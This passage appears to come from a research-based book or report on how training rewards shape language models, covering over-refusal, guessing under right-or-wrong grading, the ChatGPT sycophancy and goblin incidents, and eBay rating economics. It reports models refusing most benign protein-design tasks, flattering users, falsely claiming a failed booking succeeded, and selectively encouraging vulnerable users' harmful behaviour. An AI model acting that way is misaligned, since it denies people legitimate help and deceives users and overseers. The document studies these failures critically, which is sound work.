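A later and much larger test, OR-Bench, compared 32 models and found that safer ones tended to refuse more harmless requests, according to Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) in *RefusalBench*. This fits the incentive account, but the correlation doesn't show which part of the models' training caused the refusals.

### Grading what the answer contains

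Refusal training teaches a model to either comply fully or refuse, depending on the request. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how a model trained this way can comply when it shouldn't and refuse when it shouldn't. They asked OpenAI's o3 the same technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material in two wordings. The model answered the neutral wording in full and refused the blunter one, although a full answer to either would have contained the same information.

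Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, grades the content of the answer. A reward model gives it a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r=h\times s$$

An answer that clearly breaks the safety policy gets $s=0$, while a minor or borderline violation gets an intermediate score. An answer can score well on helpfulness by doing what the user asked, but it can also earn credit by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative. Some invented scores show the effect on a request that the model can't safely fulfil.

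| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, dangerous instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Explanation and a safe alternative | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A bare refusal no longer easily earns a good reward. Before this stage, OpenAI also trains the model on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance without operational details, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives. OpenAI also changed the test in its policy on illicit behaviour from whether the user wants advice on wrongdoing to whether the answer would make harmful action materially easier. The model should still refuse a user who states an intention to do harm.

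The product's weakness is that it can't go below zero, so a severe violation loses the model only the reward that another response would have earned. If a safe alternative earns 0.5 and a full answer would be perfectly helpful, the break-even formula gives the full answer a higher expected reward whenever its chance of passing the safety check is above 50%. The model's caution therefore depends on how accurately it can predict that check and how well safe alternatives score.

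Yuan and colleagues tested the approach by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, identical except that one used refusal training and the other used safe-completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. For each pair of models, three to five outside reviewers per prompt, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Comparisons judged more helpful |
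|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completions) | 90% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Clearly unsafe answers fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half from o3 to GPT-5. The controlled comparison is the better evidence, because GPT-5 also differed from o3 in its architecture, data and general ability. But even the controlled comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward formula, since the two versions also had different training examples.

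An AI grader gave similar results on about 9,000 prompts. Its helpfulness scores rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1 and a response with safety education scores 2, so much of the gain could come from politer and more informative refusals. The improvement was small on harmless requests, where unnecessary refusals would show up.

The grader also measured helpfulness only for answers it had already judged safe, and OpenAI wrote the grader's criteria. In the controlled experiment, the version trained with safe-completions was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe. They found a similar shift in severity on 620 prompts related to biological risks, where 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared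 with 42.7% of o3's.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of just refusing.

### Refusal rates in 2026

Models now seem to refuse few ordinary requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares three models on 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Beam refused 2.3%, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. These figures are a rough upper limit on refusals of harmless requests, because some harmful prompts may have remained after WildChat's compilers removed toxic ones. An AI judge classified the responses, so its mistakes also affect the rates.

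Beam complied less often with harmless requests related to its safety categories, but its developers found that this did not extend to ordinary requests. Weidener and colleagues found much larger differences in biology. They wrote three versions of each of 47 protein-design tasks, one with a benign human protein as the target, one with a borderline protein, and one with a protein that had potential for misuse.

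Across 19 models, overall refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%, with Kimi K2.6 the highest. That model must have refused more than 80% of the benign prompts, even if it refused every borderline and dual-use one. In automated research, a refusal can stop a whole sequence of steps, so models with high refusal rates may be unusable for some legitimate work.

A low refusal rate is not necessarily better. Weidener and colleagues also tested 15 requests that a safe model should refuse, with five attempts at each. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused only one attempt in 75. The researchers measured how well each model distinguished between requests by subtracting its refusal rate on benign prompts from its rate on dual-use prompts. Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, 0.787, although six models refused more often overall.

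These results don't isolate the effect of training penalties, because some refusals came from filters that providers place around their models. For instance, 99.8% of refusals by Anthropic's models had the same recorded reason. Weidener and colleagues think this fits a few standard templates better than separate decisions by the model. A filter can refuse harmless requests even if the model behind it has learned to answer them.

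### When guessing is free

The incentive reverses when a wrong answer carries no penalty. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. The penalty $c$ is zero, so the break-even chance of success is also zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that declining is never the best response under such a rule.

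Suppose a model has to name the birthdays of 1,000 strangers, with no information about them. If it guesses every time, it will get about three right and 997 wrong. It will still outscore a model that admits it doesn't know.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, allowed partial credit but could still score an admission of ignorance below a fairly good answer that contained false claims. Benchmarks don't train a model directly, but developers who choose training methods by their benchmark scores will tend to choose ones that encourage guessing. Training itself also encourages guessing if the reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else.

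Right-or-wrong grading also gives no credit for a clarifying question, so a model graded this way has no reason to ask one, even if the prompt is ambiguous. Composer, by contrast, learned to ask too many questions because asking let it avoid a penalty.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the required confidence is $t$, a wrong answer costs

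$$c=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Solving the break-even formula for the penalty gives 1 at a threshold of 50% and 9 at 90%. For 75%, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.

Stating the threshold in the prompt also lets a model vary its caution by task, so it can guess a film title in a quiz but decline to guess a drug dose. A fixed, unstated penalty sets one level of caution for every question.

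The 2025 paper supports this proposal with mathematics and a review of benchmarks, not with a training experiment. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in 2026. Scoring is only part of the explanation. Kalai and colleagues argue that, before any grading begins, learning to predict text produces false statements about facts that appear only once in the training data.

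Right-or-wrong grading, Cursor's rewards and refusal training push models in different directions, but each side effect depends on the easiest way to avoid the penalty. For Composer that was a broken tool call or a question, for a safety-trained model it can be a refusal, and under right-or-wrong grading it is a guess. A heavier penalty on bad work only increases the incentive to take that action, without changing which action is easiest.

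Developers can calculate in advance the reward for asking, refusing, guessing and producing invalid output. They also need to count how often the model does each, since the average reward can rise while the model does less of the work. But incentives don't explain every such change. DPO made two models refuse fewer unsafe requests even though nothing in the training rewarded compliance.

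## Two ChatGPT incidents: flattery and goblins

Rewards for good answers can have side effects too. OpenAI has traced two unwanted changes in ChatGPT at least partly to them. In April 2025, an update led the chatbot to flatter its users. From November 2025, newer models mentioned goblins more and more often.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

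The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tended to please people at the expense of honesty or good judgement. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the chatbot told a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

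The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy, and that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting it.

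An added reward can weaken an existing one without altering it. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs score has weight $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the candid answer's lead is

$$(1-w)(0.8-0.6)+w(0.5-0.9)=0.2-0.6w$$

Training favours the flattering answer when the weight is above one third, even though the main signal still scores the candid answer higher. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish the weights it used.

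How much the thumbs data contributed to the flattery is unknown. OpenAI shipped several changes together and published no comparison with a version that had all of them except the thumbs reward. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in the New York Times that the company concluded internally that it had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. They drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, but their article includes no measurements to support this conclusion.

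Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the restored version, from late March. A reward introduced in April can't explain that version's flattery. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the problem, mentions thumbs data as part of how the company teaches its models in general, so earlier versions may have learned from such data in some other way.

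Research on other models doesn't settle the matter either. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), the evidence that preference training increases sycophancy is mostly observational. It is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both are responsible.

### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, had experts try it, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The model did well on the test questions, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some experts said the model felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery.

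The A/B test also looked good. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it each day. OpenAI decided that these results outweighed the experts' doubts, and later said this was the wrong decision.

OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other measures. If the new version had learned to earn approval through flattery, that flattery would also have raised its test score. The good result was therefore weak evidence that the new reward had worked as intended.

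Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction because it believed it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### What a thumb measures

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records that a user chose to react and whether the reaction was positive. OpenAI doesn't give the share of answers that users rate in either of its accounts. The nearest published figure is for Meta's chatbot, where users can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a message. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages receive one. Thumbs may be more common, but if their rate is similarly low, a small group of enthusiastic users could supply much of the data.

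The people who click may also differ from other users. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 people in May 2023 about feedback on ChatGPT. More than three quarters were aged 18 to 34, and 63.1% were men, though this may reflect recruitment through social media, technical forums and a paid survey site. At the time, clicking either thumb opened a box for comments, with checkboxes about whether the answer was helpful, true and harmless, but a reward that uses only the click leaves out those reasons.

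Clicks do carry information about satisfaction. Han and colleagues compared new users' first-day ratings with whether they were still active in their second week. A share of thumbs-up 10 percentage points higher was associated with 5% higher odds of staying, and the same difference in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may both rate it well and keep using it.

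Accuracy is harder to infer from a click because users often can't check an answer. Han and colleagues examined messages that had received hearts and found encouraging messages, pleasant endings to conversations, and factual answers that users believed to be correct. A reward model trained on the hearts was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores, since users seldom react warmly to a refusal.

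*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. These conversations received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Where there were signs that the harm had occurred, ratings were still above average if users had come to hold distorted beliefs, but well below average if their value judgements or actions had been distorted. One plausible reason is that people can regret an action but don't know that a belief is false while they hold it.

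### Praise as a message

Even well-informed people may not use ratings the way a training algorithm is designed to interpret them. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering a garden. On each trial, participants watched a dog take one step and chose a response on a scale from an electric shock to a few treats.

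Many participants rewarded each correct step. That makes sense if the dog takes a reward to mean that the step was right. But a dog that only wants as many treats as possible would do better to keep going back to repeat the rewarded steps and never enter the house. Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that rewarded at least one such loop. On average, a dog that walked up the path and back through the garden to its starting point would have collected a net reward of 1.20, and the strongest single reward was 1.

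A chatbot could face a similar loop if training added up the ratings in a conversation. Suppose a user ignores routine correct answers but gives a thumbs-up when the model fixes a mistake. The model would then score higher by making a mistake and fixing it than by being right the first time. Training that scores each answer separately would avoid this loop, but it would still treat the thumbs-up as something to maximize rather than as a comment on the correction.

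People show the same habit when they interpret punishment. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if both communicate the same message. Someone who clicks thumbs-down may likewise expect the developer or the model to work out what they meant, but the policy-gradient update uses only the sign and size of the reward.

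### Adding hearts to the reward

Han and colleagues ran the closest published test of how a reward based on users' clicks affects a model. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with rewards for helpfulness and safety. The versions differed only in the weight given to a third reward, which came from a model that predicted whether a message would receive a heart. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

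| Weight of the heart reward | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The reward increased hearts, although the confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1% to 19%. The model also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Its helpfulness and safety scores both fell, although the paper's introduction says the training maintained helpfulness and safety.

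The goodbyes are a failure of credit assignment. Users tended to leave a heart as they finished a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Users probably weren't responding to the word itself, but training still made it more common. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one conversation, the version with the highest weight on hearts kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

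The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real rate of reactions. But hearts were an incomplete measure of a good answer. The experiment supports OpenAI's view that adding user feedback can shift a model's behaviour, though users can express only approval with a heart, and the researchers did not measure agreement with users' opinions.

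### An early warning from simulated users

Before the ChatGPT incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had studied more harmful behaviour in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users rated the model poorly if it admitted the failure, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

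In another setting, simulated users asked for support with problems such as drug use. Only 2% of them rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, but the model learned to recognize these users from their background and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed no difference from the original model, and they showed none when only 2% of users were vulnerable. An average over many users or test questions can therefore hide a serious change that affects few people.

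The researchers also had another model flag harmful conversations, which they removed from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying, but it began to discourage users from booking at all, a workaround similar to Composer's clarifying questions.

These results show what such training can produce, but they don't measure how often this happens in commercial products. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected problems, and they describe some of the simulated feedback as unrealistic. They argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers.

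### What a complaint adds to a thumbs-down

Users often tell a model what they dislike about its answer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much that information helps in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had a model plant errors in good answers, for instance by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial condition from a database command. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to improve the answers with different amounts of feedback. The table shows how often each model fixed the planted error.

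| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The feedback in the second row is the closest to a thumbs-down. It helped both models, but instructions for a fix helped about three times as much. The models read the feedback while revising and did not train on it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect similar benefits in training but did not test this.

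They also found a problem with using AI judges to evaluate such corrections. When only the revision written with feedback had fixed the planted error, the judge, a stronger model called Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred that revision 80.9% of the time if Qwen had written both revisions, but only 54.6% of the time if Gemini 3 Flash had. The judge did worst on errors that a capable model had failed to fix without feedback, and it tended to favour changes in style.

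The judge's success rate for Gemini 3 Flash was only 34% with complaints from real conversations. That figure is less reliable because an AI model also decided which revisions had resolved the complaint. Its decisions agreed well with those of human annotators on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24).

This may help explain why earlier studies found user feedback disappointing. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that using the content of feedback, as well as whether it was positive or negative, improved results on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that automatic evaluation had hidden the benefit. Their results make this plausible, but confirming it would require a training experiment with reliable human judgements.

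Real feedback mixes faults with personal wishes, as SLIFT's results also suggested. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort complaints, and it classified only 47.9% as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. A thumbs-down alone would not distinguish those complaints from the rest.

### How goblins entered ChatGPT

ChatGPT's mentions of goblins are easier to study than its flattery, because a program can count them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first noticed the habit in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, and a researcher who had seen it mention creatures a few times asked colleagues to include them in a check of its verbal habits. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

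The increase was larger in GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. The system prompt for this personality, Nerdy, included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the word appeared about 78 times as often per Nerdy response as per response elsewhere.

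The prompt could have explained some of that, so OpenAI looked at the training rewards. Investigators used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to outputs with the creature words. The percentage doesn't show how much higher those scores were.

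Training rewarded mentions of goblins unintentionally. The reward applied to a whole output, and creature metaphors apparently tended to occur in outputs that scored well for playfulness. As with the goodbyes in Meta's chatbot, training reinforced a feature that was correlated with approval.

### From one personality to the others

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions of the creatures became more common with the prompt during training, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. The two rates could still be very different. For example, if mentions rose from 10 to 30 per 1,000 answers with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.1 to 0.3 per 1,000 without it.

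The softmax formula may explain this. Raising a word's logit by $\delta$ multiplies its odds by $e^\delta$, whatever they were before. If training raised the logit of "goblin" by about 1.1 both with and without the prompt, the odds would triple in each case. OpenAI did not report the logits, so this is a conjecture.

OpenAI also describes a loop through which the habit could grow:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
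2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain creature words.
3. The model uses those words more often in the outputs it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of these outputs as examples for a model to imitate.
5. Imitating them makes the words more likely still.

When a model's outputs are reused as training examples, a later model can learn to mention goblins from them even if nobody rewards it for doing so. OpenAI found many creature words in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5. This supports the explanation, but OpenAI did not measure how much of the increase came from reused outputs and how much from the original reward.

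*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a controlled parallel. A judge model, instructed to have a preference unrelated to the task, scored another model's outputs, and the preference passed to the trained model through the scores alone. To find out what carried it, the researchers scored each output with two judges that had different preferences. They then trained on

$$r=c+\alpha s$$

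where $c$ is the average of the two scores and $s$ is half their difference. With $\alpha=1$, this is the original judge's reward. With $\alpha=0$, the preference no longer passed to the model, although $s$ had accounted for only a few per cent of the reward's variance. A small but consistent bias in a reward can therefore be enough. The effect was fragile in at least one case, where it disappeared when the researchers reworded the sentence stating the preference.

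### Removing the goblins

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also filtered creature words out of its training data and removed the reward that favoured creatures. Because it made the last two changes together and published no results for either alone, their separate effects are unknown.

Choosing which words to filter took some judgement, because removing every animal would have removed good answers too. Investigators found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal habits, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI gives no examples, but "frog" belongs in answers about ponds or biology, whereas a goblin in an answer about software is probably a habit.

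GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the repairs came too late for it. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did with that personality off. When employees noticed the habit in Codex, OpenAI added a written instruction to the model's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the wording, which bans talk of goblins and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The exception marks where the correction does not apply, much as C3PO's near-scope examples do in training. But the instruction leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove it.

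The goblins spread because of a reward, so the case is only indirect evidence about penalties. Suppose a word has probability $p$, and training gives an advantage of $A$ when the model writes it and zero otherwise. With a step size of $\eta$, the average change in the word's logit per attempt is

$$\eta\,A\,p\,(1-p)$$

If $A$ is positive, a rare word becomes more common, so the model is rewarded for it more often and the average push grows. A word that goes from one answer in 1,000 to one in 100 receives about ten times the push. If $A$ is negative, the word becomes rarer and the push shrinks. Penalties also have side effects, but there is no reason to expect them to spread as far as the goblins did.

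## What negative ratings do to sellers on eBay and other marketplaces

Training converts a thumbs-down into a change in a model's probabilities, whatever the rater meant by it, but a person who receives a bad rating can choose how to respond. Buyers have rated sellers on eBay since 1996, and economists have studied how sellers react to bad ratings. Some sellers improved, but others seem to have become less careful, and many gave the buyer a bad rating in return.

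### Two kinds of rating

In eBay's classic feedback, a buyer can rate the seller as positive, neutral or negative after a sale and add a short comment. The rating is a whole-response rating of the sale, and the comment can explain it. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) classified 470 negative comments by buyers. Buyers complained of poor communication in 43.0% of them, an item that never arrived in 38.3%, an item in poor condition in 18.1%, slow shipping in 11.5% and unfair shipping charges in 4.7%. Some buyers gave more than one reason. The paper argues that sellers could have fixed most of these faults at little cost.

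In May 2007, eBay added detailed seller ratings, which let buyers also give one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. Sellers saw only their averages over the past 12 months, and only after at least ten buyers had rated them, so they couldn't tell which buyer had given which stars. These ratings identify a kind of fault but not the particular place where it occurred, unlike the marks that paid annotators make on a model's answer.

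### After the first negative rating

Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, assembled the histories of many eBay sellers. A seller's sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week afterwards. At those rates, 100 sales a week would become 163 after ten weeks of growth, or 43 after ten weeks of decline. Later negative ratings had much less effect on sales but arrived 25% faster than the first.

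Sales fall after a negative rating largely because buyers can see it and go elsewhere. Further negative ratings also arrive faster, which suggests that sellers change their behavior too. A model in Cabral and Hortaçsu's 2004 draft predicts that the first negative rating lowers a seller's effort as well as their reputation.

A simplified calculation shows how a penalty could make someone less careful. Suppose that taking care costs a seller $c$ per sale and lowers the chance of a bad sale from $b_0$ to $b_1$. If buyers report a share $q$ of bad sales, and the next negative rating would cost the seller $V$ in lost business, care pays only when

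$$q\,(b_0-b_1)\,V>c$$

Cabral and Hortaçsu found that later negative ratings mattered much less than the first. In an invented example, taking care costs a seller \$1 per sale and reduces bad sales from 6 in 100 to 2 in 100, and buyers report half of the bad sales. Care then prevents two negative ratings per 100 sales for \$100, so it pays if the next negative rating would cost the seller more than \$50. If the first negative rating costs \$100 and the second costs \$20, the seller has a reason to take care until the first one arrives and none afterwards.

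The negative ratings may come faster for reasons other than reduced effort. A seller who falls ill or takes on too many orders may get several bad ratings in a row without choosing to try less hard. Buyers may also complain more readily about a seller who already has a complaint on record.

The evidence on sellers who leave is similarly ambiguous. Cabral and Hortaçsu found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and that sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before leaving. The negative ratings may have caused them to leave, or sellers who already planned to leave may have given worse service because they had little reason to protect their reputations.

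### How sellers punished honest buyers

The calculation above also depends on how often buyers report a bad sale. Until 2008, eBay sellers could rate buyers too, and they used this to discourage complaints. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 transactions in seven countries from 2006 and 2007. The researchers were advising eBay on its feedback system, and eBay let them publish results from its data.

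Buyers and sellers each left feedback about 70% of the time. Both left it in 64% of transactions, compared with the 49% expected if they had decided independently. Their ratings were also much more alike when the seller went second (a correlation of 0.88) than when the buyer did (0.35). Sellers who left a negative rating after receiving one typically did so within a day.

The counts suggest that buyers who complained honestly risked retaliation. Bolton and colleagues grouped negative, neutral and later withdrawn ratings as "problematic". Among transactions that both sides rated, buyers left problematic feedback in 8,163, and sellers did the same in 4,924 of these, or 60%. When the buyer's rating was positive, the seller's was problematic in fewer than one case in 1,000. The order and timing of the ratings make retaliation the likely explanation for many of the 4,924 cases, though in some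 of them both sides may have had a reason to complain.

A buyer who complained could receive a negative rating in retaliation and later lose customers as a seller, because eBay combined users' ratings as buyers and sellers into one score. About 65% of users in one of the researchers' datasets had both bought and sold. Many dissatisfied buyers probably stayed silent to avoid retaliation. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by the economists Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of transactions, far more than the ratings showed.

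In the calculation, fear of retaliation lowers $q$. If buyers report only one bad sale in ten, taking care pays only if the next negative rating would cost the seller more than \$250. The seller in the example would never have a financial reason to take care, even with a perfect record.

### The 2008 rule

In January 2008, eBay announced that, starting in May, sellers could leave buyers only a positive rating or none. It said sellers left retaliatory feedback eight times as often as buyers. The rule did not apply to detailed seller ratings, which were already safe from retaliation, so Klein and colleagues could use these ratings to measure how sellers behaved before and after the change.

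The researchers followed about 5,200 sellers. The average detailed rating rose from 4.706 to 4.764 stars. Most sellers' averages were so close together that this small rise was enough to move a seller from roughly the 40th percentile of the earlier ratings to the 60th. Sellers who had been below the median gained 0.090 stars, against 0.032 for those above it. When the researchers grouped sellers by their ratings from August 2007, the weaker sellers' scores still rose only after the rule changed, so the gap isn't just poor scores drifting back towards the average.

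Classic feedback at first moved in the opposite direction. The share of positive ratings fell by about 0.7 percentage points among users who mainly sold as soon as the rule took effect, then began to recover. It did not change among users who mainly bought. This is the pattern to expect if buyers first reported bad service they had been afraid to mention, and sellers then improved.

Klein and colleagues had no similar marketplace without the new rule to use as a control group. They considered other explanations for the rise, including changes to how eBay displayed listings, discounts for large sellers and the state of the economy, and concluded that none was likely to account for it. They also checked whether unhappy buyers had stopped leaving detailed ratings once they could safely leave a negative classic one, but the number of detailed ratings per classic rating had risen slightly. This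 check doesn't rule out the possibility that buyers still left detailed ratings but gave milder ones because they had already complained openly.

Klein and colleagues also checked whether the average had improved because bad sellers left. By May 2009, 33% of poorly rated sellers had left, compared with 18% of the others, but their rate of leaving did not rise sharply when the rule changed. The researchers therefore conclude that sellers mostly chose to improve.

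Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, examined the same rule and also found that the quality of the marketplace improved, but they reached a different conclusion about why. They attribute 49–77% of the improvement to low-quality sellers leaving or losing market share, and the rest to sellers providing better service.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Klein and colleagues tracked individual sellers, so their estimate of the improvement in ratings leaves out any gain from customers moving from bad sellers to good ones. Hui and colleagues include that gain. Klein and colleagues also studied only sellers with enough sales to have a detailed rating, and their sample had an unusually large share of big professional sellers, who may have had more to lose by leaving.

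Their finding on departures is also imprecise. About 1.2% of sellers left each month before the rule, and the estimated increase was 0.04 percentage points. The margin of error runs from a fall of 0.31 points to a rise of 0.39, which would be a third more departures.

They also found no sudden fall in the number of ratings that poorly rated sellers received, which they used as a measure of activity. But that number was an average over as many as 12 months, so even a sudden loss of business would have shown up only gradually. The number did decline after the change, by about 0.6 ratings a month from a level of 39. However, the rule may not be the reason, because the number for well-rated sellers stopped growing at about the same time.

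Both teams agree that quality rose once buyers could complain safely, but they disagree about how much of the rise came from sellers learning to do better.

### Testing other designs in a laboratory

Before eBay adopted detailed ratings, Bolton and colleagues compared two ways to reduce retaliation. One was blind feedback, in which neither side sees the other's rating until both have left one or the deadline has passed. The other kept the open ratings and added a separate buyer-only rating, hidden from the seller.

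Both could also discourage people from recording successful sales, because some good ratings were reciprocal. Sellers would rate a buyer positively and then ask for the same in return. When RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for work, switched to blind feedback in 2005, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but programmers also received ratings less often. The average rating hardly changed.

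The researchers ran an experiment with 192 students, who traded for 60 rounds. In each round, three buyers bid for an item, and the seller then chose its quality, from 0% to 100%. Full quality cost the seller 100 units of play money and was worth between 100 and 300 to the buyer. The software collected the payment automatically, so sellers never had a legitimate complaint about buyers, and any negative rating they gave was clearly retaliation.

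| | Open ratings | Blind ratings | Open ratings plus a private seller rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left feedback | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left feedback | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Correlation between the two sides' open or blind ratings | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Gain in total value from trade, compared with open ratings | – | 16% | 27% |

Blind ratings reduced the correlation but also made people less willing to leave feedback. The private rating had little effect on participation. Retaliation in the open ratings seems to have continued, since the correlation remained high, but buyers had a second way to report poor quality. Sellers who could receive a private rating chose quality about 20 percentage points higher, allowing for price and the round of the game. The gains from blind ratings were smaller and could have been due to chance.

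In every version, quality fell towards zero in the last rounds. The students gave good service only while a good reputation could still earn them money, so they had not come to prefer giving it.

### Do four ratings carry more information than one?

The private rating in the laboratory had only one question, which asked buyers how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, with the statement "The quality was satisfactory." The benefit came from protecting the buyer, and perhaps from having five options instead of three. The result doesn't support asking more detailed questions, because the rating didn't divide the sale into separate aspects.

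eBay's own detailed ratings did divide it, into four. The averages for all four aspects followed very similar paths before and after the 2008 rule, similar enough that Klein and colleagues combined them into one score. Sellers may have improved in every respect at once. Another possibility is the halo effect, in which a person's overall impression colours each separate judgement. A buyer who is delighted with a camera may give five stars for shipping charges without remembering what they were.

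Ratings alone can't separate these explanations. A direct test would change one aspect of the service and keep the others the same. For example, if a seller cut shipping charges for a random half of buyers and those buyers also gave higher marks for communication than the other half, the difference would be a halo effect.

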